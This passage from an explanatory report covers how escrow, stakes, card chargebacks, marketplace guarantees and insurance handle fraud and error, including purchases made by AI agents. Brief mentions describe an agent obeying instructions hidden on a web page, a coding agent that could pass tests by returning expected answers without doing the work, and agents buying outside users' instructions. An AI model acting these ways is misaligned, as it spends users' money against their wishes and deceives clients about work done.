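That result depends on a holder who doesn't steal the deposit and a judge who decides correctly. The holder and the judge may be the same person. With escrow, the buyer has to trust them instead of the seller, and the seller has to trust them too. The two sides also need a rule for what happens to the money if the buyer doesn't respond, because a satisfied buyer may never confirm that the goods arrived.

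### How Alipay began

Alibaba, which had focused on selling goods for businesses, launched the consumer marketplace Taobao after eBay announced plans in 2003 to enter the Chinese market. Taobao attracted millions of users, but they had little reason to trust each other, according to The Conversation. Shoppers had learned to be wary of fake goods and false advertising, MIT Technology Review reported. In 2004 Alibaba created Alipay to hold buyers' payments in escrow. PayPal, by contrast, paid the merchant as soon as the buyer placed an order, according to O'Reilly's *The Chinese e-Merging Market*.

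By 2014 Alipay was handling more than 80 million transactions a day, though many were bill payments and transfers that didn't involve escrow. On Taobao it released the money when the buyer confirmed receipt, or ten days after shipment if the buyer did nothing, according to TechNode (2014). Parcels within China normally arrived in that time, but a buyer whose parcel was late or broken had to act before the deadline to stop the payment. The delay cost sellers little, about 0.27 yuan on a 100-yuan sale at 10% annual interest.

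An escrow service holds each payment only briefly, but millions of payments add up to a very large balance. At the end of November 2019, Chinese payment companies held 1.48 trillion yuan ($213 billion) of customers' money, mostly prepayments for goods and services. Alipay and WeChat Pay have historically accounted for 90% of such balances. Companies used to earn interest on this money, which made up as much as 80% of profit at some smaller firms, according to Caixin's *PBOC Backtracks on 'No Interest' Policy for Third-Party Payment Providers* (2020). Escrow can look free to its users because the holder earns interest on their deposits.

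Alipay began without the appropriate licences, so its first users relied mainly on Alibaba's interest in keeping Taobao going. China's central bank started licensing payment companies in 2011. Worried about fraud and embezzlement, it made them put customers' money in special bank accounts in 2013. In 2017 it ordered them to move 20% of the money to accounts under its own control, and raised the share to 100% by January 2019. From August 2019 the central bank paid 0.35% interest, a tenth of which went into a protection fund for the industry. At the November 2019 balance, the fund would receive about 520 million yuan a year.

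### What Evolution's operators did with the deposits

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through anonymity software such as Tor, where people buy illegal drugs and other contraband with bitcoin. Neither side can go to court, so these markets need escrow even more than Taobao did. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) describes the usual arrangement. The buyer sends bitcoin to the market's own wallet, the vendor ships the goods, and the market pays the vendor when the buyer confirms delivery. If the buyer stays silent, the market pays after a few weeks. Airbnb similarly holds a guest's payment, but only until 24 hours after check-in.

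Some vendors disliked waiting for their money. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports that some on Agora, one of the largest markets, advertised that buyers had to release the money before the goods arrived. Those buyers were paying first, as they would without escrow.

In March 2015 a rival market called Evolution closed without warning, and its operators disappeared with the deposits. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that some merchants put the loss above $12 million. One buyer thought users should have expected it, since the two operators had previously run a forum for credit card fraud.

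Even operators with a cleaner past are tempted to steal the deposits they hold. If a market takes a 4% fee and holds each payment for 15 days, it holds 15 days' worth of sales at any moment and earns 4% of a day's sales each day. It would need 15/0.04 = 375 days of honest fees to match what it could steal today. This figure doesn't depend on sales volume, so a bigger market is no safer. Operators who expect the police to shut them down within a year do better by stealing. Silk Road, the first of these markets, lasted only from 2011 to 2013. Some operators were still honest, and when Agora closed by choice in August 2015, users got their money back.

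Multi-signature payment was meant to fix this. The buyer sends the money to a bitcoin address with three keys, held by the buyer, the vendor and the market, and any two of them can move it. If the buyer is satisfied, the buyer and vendor release the money together. If they disagree, the market sides with one of them. The market can't take the deposit alone because it has only one key. By July 2017, four of the five most popular drug markets offered a version of this, according to the Global Drug Policy Observatory's *Updating Escrow* (2017). Evolution and other markets had kept the older kind of escrow largely because they had no better alternative.

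However, an operator who also poses as a vendor holds two keys, which is enough to steal the money of anyone who orders from that vendor. A third key also does not help the market judge whether a package arrived. If the market vanishes and the buyer refuses to sign, the money stays in escrow because the vendor has only one key.

### Credit from a freight broker

In escrow, the buyer puts up the money before the work is done. Freight brokers deal with the problem of who goes first by lending instead. The broker owes the trucker its money whether or not the shipper has paid, so it pays the trucker from its own funds and collects from the shipper afterward.

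On a load with the median margin of $165, or 13%, the shipper pays about $1,270 and the carrier gets about $1,105. Suppose the broker pays the carrier five days after delivery and the shipper pays the broker 40 days later. At 8% annual interest, lending $1,105 for those 40 days costs the broker about $10. If the shipper goes bankrupt and pays nothing, the broker loses $1,105, which is the margin on nearly seven loads. The broker therefore has to judge shippers' finances as well as carriers' safety.

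Truckers could defeat one kind of double brokering by insisting on escrow. In the earlier example, an impostor collected $1,700 from the real broker after promising a trucker $1,900 that it never meant to pay. If the trucker had refused to move until the $1,900 was in escrow, the impostor would have had to put up its own money and would have lost $200 on the load. Escrow would be less likely to deter cargo thieves. The average theft reported in 2025 was worth about $270,000, and a thief would be willing to deposit $1,900 to have an honest trucker deliver a load of that value to the wrong warehouse.

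Escrow would also tie up honest brokers' cash. A broker with 100 loads a day would need about $770,000 more in working capital if it had to pay for each load a week earlier than it does now. Small brokers would find that hardest, so truckers might have fewer, though safer, customers.

### A program as the holder

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that one such program can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. Nobody can sue, jail or shame an AI agent, but this isn't necessary when the program already controls the money. Xu also points out that an AI agent can use a blockchain without a government identity document, and that agents may make payments of a fraction of a cent, far less than a card processor's minimum fee of about 30 cents.

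People and companies own AI agents, so a cheated customer can sue the owner, which weakens the argument about lawsuits. That argument holds best where the owner is anonymous or the sum is too small for a court. Even with automatic payment, someone still has to judge the work. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that blockchains cannot determine whether an AI agent's reasoning is correct or its information true.

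Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow program for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Each job has a client, a provider who does the work and an evaluator who decides whether to release the money. A job runs as follows:

1. The client opens the job with a description, an evaluator and a deadline. It can name the provider at once or choose one later, for example after taking bids.
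2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client deposits it in the program.
3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash of the finished file.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the program pays the provider minus any fees. Or the evaluator rejects it, and the program refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

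The client can't withdraw the money on its own after depositing it, so the provider can start work without worrying that the payment will disappear. The standard has no appeals process, and a rejection or an expiry is final.

The fifth step reverses Alipay's rule. If the evaluator's server has crashed, a provider that submits perfect work gets nothing, while the client gets a refund and may already have the file. In the sample code published with the standard, the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline, but only if nobody has already claimed the refund. The code also accepts any deadline more than five minutes away, so a provider has to read the terms before starting.

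### Who can abuse the escrow program

The client chooses the evaluator and may choose itself. A client that does so can reject good work and still keep it, so the provider again takes the risk of delivering first. Crapis and colleagues include this option for jobs with no third party, and it makes sense when both AI agents belong to one company. Between strangers, the provider is safer if an independent evaluator receives the work and the client sees it only after a decision.

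Someone in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread asked why the client couldn't release the money itself, since that would be quicker in the usual case of no dispute. Letting the client approve work but not reject it wouldn't harm the provider. Developers could build this rule into an evaluator program, but the standard doesn't include it.

The evaluator can be a program, possibly one that the client wrote. In their discussion of fair exchange, Pagnia and colleagues warned that a buyer who supplies the checking program can make it send the item to the buyer and then report that the item failed. They suggested running the checker only in a sealed environment where it can't send messages, or choosing it from a library that the third party provides.

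People who deposit money in an escrow program may still have to trust whoever runs it. In the sample code, an administrator can replace the program while it holds deposits, and can raise fees on jobs already under way to as much as 100% of the payment. The standard requires neither power, but anyone who uses a copy that includes them is trusting the administrator much as Evolution's users trusted its operators. The sample code also omits a protection that the standard requires, which is that the client states the price it expects when it deposits the money, so that the provider can't raise it at the last moment. Few users could spot any of this by reading the code. As Pagnia and colleagues put it, trusting a third party's program means trusting the experts who inspected it.

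An evaluator can also take bribes. A provider that has done no work would gain by splitting a payment of 100 with an evaluator who approves the job. In the *ERC-8183* thread, one developer proposed making evaluators put up money that they lose if they judge badly, and assigning them at random so that clients can't pick a friend. The developer noted that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. An evaluator with 50 open jobs worth 100 each could approve them all on the same day, so it would need more than 5,000 at stake. Someone would also have to decide when an evaluator had judged badly. When one project of this kind reported to the thread, it was still on a test network and did not yet require evaluators to put up any money.

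There is little real use to report. The standard is still a draft, though BNB Chain has already shipped the first live version, according to a company blog, BlockEden.xyz (2026). *ERC-8183* (Noda, 2026), a post on the same blog, reported in March that AI agents had paid one another $3 million through the Agent Commerce Protocol, an earlier system run by Virtuals, a company that helped write the standard. That is about what shippers pay for 2,400 truckloads. The post doesn't give the share of jobs that evaluators rejected, which would help show whether the judging works.

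### Paying without holding

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software pay for something on the web as part of the request for it. The buyer's agent signs a payment, and a service called a facilitator carries it out. Nobody holds the money or checks what the seller sends back. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* reports that x402 had processed more than 100 million payments by late 2025. That figure covers ordinary apps as well as AI agents, and counts payments, not dollars.

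Paying first, without escrow, makes sense when the price is tiny. An ERC-8183 job normally takes at least five blockchain transactions, for opening the job, setting the price, depositing, submitting and approving. In the registry study by Xiong and colleagues, submitting a rating cost a median of $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. If each escrow transaction costs the same, escrow on Base adds about 1.4 cents, more than 13 times the price of a tenth-of-a-cent request. If one seller in five cheats, an unprotected buyer loses 20% of the price on average, so escrow saves money only on jobs above about 7 cents on Base or nearly $1.40 on Ethereum. An evaluator's fee would raise both thresholds.

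An AI agent that makes thousands of small purchases can also stop buying from a seller after the first bad answer, losing only a tenth of a cent. This approach doesn't work for a single large job, or when the buyer can't tell a bad answer from a good one. A developer quoted by CryptoSlate complained that people verify the payment but never the work.

### How large a stake keeps a worker honest

Under plain escrow, a worker who gets caught cheating loses only the payment. Workers can also put up a stake, which is their own money that they forfeit if they cheat. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes stakes in its framework for AI agents that hire other agents. The worker posts a stake before starting. After it submits the work, a challenge period begins, and the program pays the worker if the period ends without an objection. To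 object, the client has to post a matching bond, and a panel then rules on the objection. The bond discourages the client from objecting to good work in the hope of getting it free.

The arrangements so far treat silence very differently.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay in 2014 | Alipay | Buyer | Seller gets paid after ten days |
| Darknet market's own wallet | Market's operators | Buyer | Vendor gets paid after a few weeks |
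| Multi-signature | Nobody alone | Any two of the three keyholders | Money stays locked |
| ERC-8183 | A program | Evaluator | Client gets a refund at the deadline |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | A program | Client, then a panel | Worker gets paid after the challenge period |
| x402 | Nobody | Nobody | Seller already has the money |

Paying the worker by default keeps costs low because most jobs never need a judge, but a client that doesn't check the work in time pays for whatever it received.

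The size of the stake depends on how often the checking catches a cheat. Let *P* be the price, *c* the cost of doing the work honestly, *d* the probability that a cheat gets caught, and *S* the stake. An honest worker earns *P* − *c* and gets its stake back. A cheat does no work, keeps *P* with probability 1 − *d*, and loses *S* with probability *d*, so it earns (1 − *d*)*P* − *dS* on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

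*P* − *c* ≥ (1 − *d*)*P* − *dS*.

Subtracting *P* from both sides and rearranging gives *d*(*P* + *S*) ≥ *c*. A cheat stands to lose the price and the stake, and that loss, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, has to cover what it saves by not working. The smallest stake that works is therefore

*S* = *c*/*d* − *P*,

or zero if that is negative. The table uses a price of 100 and a cost of 80, so an honest job earns 20.

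| Chance of catching a cheat | Stake needed | Honest jobs needed to earn the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 3 |
| 25% | 220 | 11 |
| 10% | 700 | 35 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 75 |

Escrow alone is enough when checking is good, but when checking is poor, the stake can be many times the price of the job. A worker with 20 jobs under way and a 25% chance of getting caught on each would need 4,400 in stakes. That is a small cost for a large firm, since the money comes back, but a newcomer can't get the jobs that would earn the stake without already having it. Xu notes that AI agents would start with no assets and proposes that they pledge their reputations instead. Such a pledge doesn't deter cheating if a new reputation costs a few cents, as it did on some of the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied.

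Doing the job badly can be harder to deter than not doing it. Suppose a worker saves 50 by spending only 30 on a sloppy version, which gets caught 20% of the time. To deter this, the stake has to satisfy 0.2 × (100 + *S*) ≥ 50, so it must be at least 150. A stake of 60 is enough to deter a worker who sends nothing and gets caught half the time.

Judges also reject good work by mistake. If they do so with probability *e*, the smallest stake becomes *c*/(*d* − *e*) − *P*, because honest workers can now lose their stake too, so cheating adds less risk. Suppose the judge catches half of all cheats and wrongly rejects one honest job in ten. The stake rises from 60 to 100, and the honest worker's average profit falls from 20 to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 80 = 0. If the judge catches only a quarter of the cheats, the stake rises to 433 and an honest worker loses 33 on average. The client would have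 to raise the price to at least 133 to attract honest workers, but the work is worth only 120 to it, so no stake would let the two trade.

### What a program can check

The chance of catching a cheat depends largely on the task. Tomašev and colleagues say cheating is easy to catch when the work is computer code or a mathematical proof that can be formally checked, so a client can hire a worker it doesn't trust at all. Pagnia and colleagues add digital money, digital signatures and copies of well-known software. A program can verify a copy of the software by comparing its hash with a published one. A hash can only confirm that a file is the expected one, so it can't verify work that nobody has done before. The hash that a provider submits under ERC-8183 records which file it handed in, but doesn't show whether the work is any good.

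Tests are more useful for new work, but workers can pass them without doing the job. Pagnia and colleagues describe a buyer who wants a text and checks it with a program that looks for certain keywords. A seller who sees the program can string the keywords together and get paid. A coding agent that can read the tests could write a program that returns the expected answers and does nothing else. Keeping the tests secret prevents this but lets a dishonest client change them afterwards. The client can show that the tests haven't changed by publishing a hash of them before the work starts and revealing them once the worker has submitted.

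Some promises are too vague for any program to check. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of software sold as "high performance", and Tomašev and colleagues mention a compelling logo and open-ended research. An AI evaluator can give an opinion on such work, but the client and the worker then depend on its judgement, which may be wrong. Even a good evaluator may not be able to judge advice when it is delivered. A client who hires an AI agent to recommend a supplier may learn a year later that the supplier was a poor choice, long after any reasonable challenge period has ended.

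Freight is difficult because the program can't inspect the cargo. It can check that a delivery document carries the right signature, but somebody at the dock has to open the trailer and look at the tomatoes. A location tracker can show where the truck went, unless a thief has faked the data, but it can't show whether cans were crushed. The receiver could also lie to get free shipping, and the program couldn't detect the lie.

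In any case, escrow would not cover the loss. If the $1,105 freight charge is in escrow and the carrier ruins a $50,000 load, a full refund covers about 2% of the damage. Most one-truck carriers could not afford a stake large enough to cover the rest.

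## Absorbing losses: who pays when fraud or error gets through

Escrow can refund no more than the deposit, and only while somebody still holds the money. Most online shoppers don't use escrow. They pay a stranger immediately and rely on an intermediary to refund them if the goods don't arrive. The intermediary seldom bears the whole loss. It pays the victim quickly, charges whomever its rules hold responsible, and absorbs what it can't collect.

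### How a card network passes a loss along

Suppose a shopper pays $400 by credit card for a desk chair that never arrives. The bank that issued the card is the issuer, and the bank that handles the shop's card payments is the acquirer. The refund normally works like this:

1. The shopper complains to the issuer, which credits the account with $400.
2. The issuer files a dispute through the card network, using a code for the type of complaint, and the $400 moves back from the acquirer to the issuer. This reversal is a chargeback.
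3. The acquirer takes the $400 from the shop and adds a fee.
4. The shop accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the shop wins, it gets the $400 back and the charge returns to the shopper's bill.
5. If the shop has closed and its account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss.

The shopper deals only with the issuer. The card network writes the rules but seldom pays for losses. Visa, for example, publishes rules that bind the financial institutions in its system, and refers cardholders with questions about a charge to their issuer.

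An acquirer can lose far more on a shop than it earns from that shop. Suppose a travel agency sells $10 million of holidays in advance and then collapses. If the acquirer kept 0.3% of those sales, it earned $30,000 but may owe up to $10 million in refunds. To limit such losses, acquirers vet shops and often hold back part of a risky shop's takings as a reserve.

When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the shop normally bears the loss. If the shop uses 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer check the buyer's identity at checkout, the loss usually moves to the issuer. Card networks spread chip cards in a similar way. Whichever party had not adopted the chip had to bear certain counterfeit losses, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*).

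The networks also penalize shops that attract too many complaints. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), Visa's monitoring program in the United States and several other regions applies to shops that have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, if these reach 1.5% of their online Visa sales. Chargeflow sells software for fighting chargebacks, so it benefits when shops worry about them.

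### What federal law guarantees

American law sets minimum protections that the networks and banks can exceed. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and the networks generally waive even that. Goods that never arrive count as a billing error. The cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to complain in writing, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute.

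Cardholders have weaker rights when a purchase is of poor quality. They must first try to resolve the problem with the shop, and the law generally covers only purchases of more than $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of home. Chargeback rules have no geographic limit, which makes them more useful for online shopping.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. If a victim hasn't reported an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, they can lose whatever the thief takes from then on. Regulation E doesn't cover a chair that arrives broken, so a buyer who paid by debit card depends on the card network's rules and the shop.

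### Guarantees from marketplaces

A marketplace can itself refund buyers and punish sellers. eBay refunds buyers whose items don't arrive or don't match the listing, and generally recovers the money from the seller. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) studies what happened when eBay, which already gave its best sellers a badge, added this protection.

eBay's guarantee made the badge less valuable, because buyers had less need to rely on it to avoid a bad seller. Sellers also improved, and low-quality sellers left eBay at a higher rate. Hui and colleagues estimated that the guarantee raised total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, by 2.7% to 13.6%. That range is wide, and eBay often changed its rules, so the study is better evidence that the guarantee helped than of how much it helped.

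Unlike the guarantee in the first section's model, eBay's guarantee makes cheating less profitable. A seller who could either keep $100 by sending nothing or earn $20 by shipping the goods makes more on average by shipping if eBay recovers the refund from the seller more than 80% of the time.

Amazon's A-to-z Guarantee covers late, missing or defective goods from the independent sellers on its site. Since 2021 Amazon has also paid claims of up to $1,000 for injuries or property damage caused by defective products, without charging sellers who follow its rules. A marketplace may absorb small claims like these to avoid arguing over them.

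In 2011, a guest ransacked an Airbnb host's home in San Francisco, and the host's account of it spread widely online. That August, Airbnb introduced a guarantee that promised hosts up to $50,000 for damage by guests. It raised the limit to $1 million the following year and later to $3 million. A host's loss can be hundreds of times the rent, so returning the payment would have covered little of it. The guarantee has conditions and excludes some property, such as cash.

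### Who pays for the guarantees

Guarantees attract false claims. A buyer who has received a chair can say that it never came, or that somebody else used the card. Merchants call this friendly fraud, though some of these buyers have forgotten the purchase.

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 items at $100 each, and 1% of its customers get a refund on a false claim and keep the goods. The shop loses $1,000 in sales and another $200 in fees, at $20 a dispute. To make up the $1,200, it must charge the other 990 customers about $1.21 more each. Customers can't see this part of the price, and those who use cash may pay it too.

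Chargeflow cites a forecast by Mastercard and Datos Insights that chargebacks will cost $36.9 billion worldwide in 2026 and $46.1 billion in 2029. Mastercard sells services that prevent disputes, so the forecast also advertises those services. The totals do not show how many claims are false.

Shops can reduce false claims by demanding more proof, but this makes it harder for honest victims to get their money back. A guarantor that charges every loss to the seller has little reason to weed out false claims.

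### Three ways an AI agent's purchase can go wrong

How both federal rules apply depends on whether the person who made the payment had authority to do so. When an AI agent makes the payment, whether it had authority depends on what went wrong.

If a thief breaks into a user's account and tells the agent to buy something, this looks like ordinary card fraud, because the thief has no authority. The user should have the usual protection. If a criminal instead hides instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them, the case is harder to classify, because the user did give the agent authority to buy and the criminal never touched the account.

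An agent can also exceed its instructions. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of a consumer who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Under Regulation E, the payment may still count as authorized because the consumer gave the agent access to the account. Regulation Z raises a similar problem because its definition of unauthorized use excludes use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulators have not yet applied either regulation's definition to AI agents.

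An agent can follow vague instructions badly. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* describes an example from lawyers at Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. The connection allows only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags, so the ticket is useless. The airline sold what the agent ordered, and the user never thought to rule out short connections.

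In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, considers fraud reasonably well handled. When an agent identifies itself properly and pays with a valid token, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk. Suresh sees no clear answer on who pays for other mistakes, and expects some shoppers to claim falsely that their agent acted against their instructions.

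### Visa's rules for AI agents

Visa introduced rules for these purchases in April 2026. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date the framework to April 18. The edition of October 24 covers AI agents in section 4.1.23, and Chargeflow lists its main requirements:

- Before an agent stores a card or acts on instructions, the cardholder must consent and pass an identity check. The instructions must have an expiry date (4.1.23.3).
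- The agent must buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and pay with the token issued for the purpose (4.1.23.4).
- An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days (4.1.23.8).
- Repeat orders need the cardholder's consent (4.1.23.9).
- The cardholder is responsible for anything the agent's provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment (4.1.23.10).
- Visa can disqualify a provider from the program (4.1.23.11).

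An agent that buys outside the user's criteria breaks Visa's rules, but the user is still responsible for the purchase. The agent's provider may lose its place in the program, but that does not refund the user. Although the provider controls how often the agent makes mistakes, Visa's rules don't make it pay for them.

The responsibility rule may have less force than its wording suggests. Visa's rules bind banks, so a cardholder's own obligations come from the contract with the issuer and from the law. A network rule cannot remove Regulation Z's $50 limit on the cardholder's liability if a thief was in control. Visa also has no separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases, and Chargeflow notes that Visa gives issuers no guidance on how to weigh the rule. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* explains that these disputes use the ordinary dispute codes, so the outcome depends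 partly on which complaint the cardholder makes.

Mastercard's public transaction rules had no provisions for AI agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them. Mastercard has handled agents through separate programs such as Agent Pay, so banks have to use rules written for human buyers to infer who pays for a loss.

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who pays by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the wrong filter, that would often be the company that built the agent. It might be the user if the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous, or the merchant if its own agent extracted worse terms. But AI companies, payment firms and shopping platforms are writing the technical standards, and Wagman points out that each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

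### Why the shop remains the seller

Whether a shop bears losses from fraud or error depends largely on whether it is the merchant of record, the business that is legally treated as the seller and must handle refunds and disputes. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves that role with the shop, and so does the Universal Commerce Protocol from Google, Shopify and others, according to Chargeflow. Under both protocols, the company running the agent can bring the shop a customer without taking on the chargeback if the customer disputes the payment.

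*Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP*, by Justt, another company that handles disputes for shops, argues that shops benefit from remaining the merchant of record because they can contest claims themselves. By contrast, it says, Perplexity's Buy With Pro service leaves shops without some of the evidence they normally use, such as the buyer's internet address.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, divides responsibility the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. According to Chargeflow's summary of the Wallet terms, OpenAI isn't the merchant and doesn't decide or pay for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

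Before each purchase, ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the shop, the items, the total, the card, the delivery details and any recurring charge, and the user approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The approval covers only what the screen shows, and Wallet asks again if an important detail changes (Park, 2026, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*). Wallet accepts American credit cards but not debit cards, so users can rely on Regulation Z instead of the weaker Regulation E.

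The user's approval also protects the shop, because it is good evidence that the user agreed to the purchase. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. The shop would then have to show that the order fell within those limits, without the user's approval of that particular purchase as evidence.

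Some companies refuse agents instead. Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets and that Amazon already stops them from buying on its site. Liability may not be the reason, but refusing the sale avoids the dispute. Shops' fraud filters, built to stop bots, may also decline agents' legitimate purchases by accident.

A shop that accepts many orders from agents could also reach Visa's monitoring limit. If 0.6% of its ordinary orders end in disputes and agents place 20% of all its orders, a dispute rate of 5.1% on the agents' orders would bring its overall rate to the 1.5% limit. Chargeflow knows of no public figure for how often agents' orders lead to disputes, so the shop cannot predict how close it will come to the limit.

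### American Express's promise

American Express has promised more than Visa. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges caused by an AI agent's mistake. Its published terms set several conditions:

- The user must have an eligible American Express credit card issued in the United States.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and connected through its developer kit.
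- The agent must send American Express a record of what the user wanted, which the user has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The user must first start a return with the shop, where possible.

If a claim succeeds, American Express would refund the full price and other reasonable charges that the mistake directly caused. It may refuse claims when the request was subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" product. Many people would use an agent to find the best product, so this could exclude a common kind of mistake.

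In its published terms, American Express only promised the protection "in the future", said that the full terms would follow, and reserved the right to change them at any time. Its April announcement listed agent registration, which the protection requires, as still in development. By November the developer kit had its first integration, ChatGPT Wallet, according to Luke Gebb, an American Express executive cited in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). The integration does not necessarily mean that American Express has begun paying claims.

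In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) asked Gebb about the cost of this protection. Gebb expected agents to make fewer mistakes over time, and customers who felt protected to spend more on American Express cards. American Express issues cards and also deals directly with many shops, so it can offer the protection without persuading thousands of banks to agree. But it has not said whether shops would bear any of the cost, as both Suresh and Chargeflow point out.

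### One $400 mistake, five ways to pay

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a black desk chair for up to $450, but only if the shop accepts returns. The agent orders a gray chair for $400 on final sale. The shop, which paid $280 for the chair, described it accurately, delivered it on time and refuses to take it back.

If a registered agent used a Visa token, the user can't honestly claim fraud. A complaint that the chair was not as described is also weak, because the chair matches the shop's listing and the issuer can point to Visa's responsibility rule. The user probably loses the $400. The shop still faces some risk. Chargeflow advises shops to be ready to show that an order matched both the listing and the user's instructions, and this order did not match the instructions.

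If the agent typed the card number into an ordinary checkout page, the shop may not know that software placed the order. Its accurate listing is still a defense, but if the user claims never to have approved the purchase, the shop will struggle to prove otherwise. 3-D Secure often can't help, because the agent looks like a suspicious device and has no phone to receive a code. If the user wins the dispute and keeps the chair, the shop loses the $280 it paid for the chair plus, say, a $20 fee, which equals its margin on two and a half such chairs.

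With American Express, the user would get the $400 back if the protection were in force and the agent met its conditions, but would first have to ask the shop to take the chair back. Color and return terms are easy to verify.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the user bears the loss because they saw a gray chair on the approval screen and approved it. Park's list of the details on that screen does not include the return policy, so a user could approve the purchase without noticing that the sale was final. If the shop had sent a different chair from the one on the screen, the user could seek a chargeback as usual.

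A payment in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, is final. FBT Gibbons notes that payments through x402 carry no right to a chargeback and none of Regulation E's protection against unauthorized transfers. The issuer can sometimes freeze the token, but usually does so for courts and police, not for buyers who want to undo a purchase. To get the money back, the user has to persuade the shop to refund it or sue.

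The table adds the other two kinds of failure. The card entries are predictions, since the networks have not explained how they would decide these cases.

| Route | Agent ignored clear instructions | Thief controlled the agent | Agent followed vague instructions badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agent on Visa | Probably the user | Usually the issuer | User |
| Card number typed in by the agent | Probably the user, or the shop if the bank accepts a fraud claim | Shop | Probably the user |
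| American Express, once its protection is in force | American Express | American Express or the shop | User |
| ChatGPT Wallet, purchase approved | User | Issuer, if the thief got past the security check | User |
| Stablecoin | User | User | User |

The company that provides the agent does not appear in the table. Users might still have a claim against it under their contract with the company or under general law, but none of these payment systems would collect the money.

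### Insurance for an agent's mistakes

Insurance could cover the gap if someone sold it at a reasonable price. Most existing products are for businesses that build or use AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that fail to perform as their developers promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A business might therefore have no claim if its agent consistently made bad choices 5% of the time, but could have one if that rate rose to 15%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

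These policies protect the business that buys them. A user with an unwanted chair would benefit only if that business owed the user a refund, and OpenAI's Wallet terms, for example, do not generally require one.

Ordinary business insurance is becoming less likely to cover losses caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and the liability of company directors. Even without an exclusion, general liability insurance would rarely pay for an error such as a chair in the wrong color, because it mainly covers injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation.

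No insurer has published claims data that outsiders could use to estimate how often shopping agents make expensive mistakes. If each mistake costs $400, the expected loss is 40 cents a purchase when one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and $8 when one in 50 does. An insurer that cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth has to charge more to cover the uncertainty or limit what the policy covers.

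Many agents run on the same AI model, so their mistakes can happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 purchases a day at $400 each, and 0.5% go wrong. It pays 500 claims a day, or $200,000. If a faulty update to the model raised the error rate to 10% for a day, the insurer would owe $4 million, as much as it normally pays in 20 days.

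## Settling disputes: who decides and on what evidence

A system for settling disputes must give the injured party a place to complain at a cost well below the loss. It also needs someone to decide what went wrong before a loss is refunded, evidence of what the two sides agreed and what happened, and the power to enforce the decision. Enforcement is necessary because a seller who has kept a stranger's money is unlikely to return it voluntarily.

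Courts offer all four, but few people would sue over a $100 purchase, especially from a seller abroad. Medieval merchants had a similar problem with partners who lived weeks of travel away. Economists have used medieval trade fairs to explain how a judge without police could still penalize cheats.

### Judges who kept records

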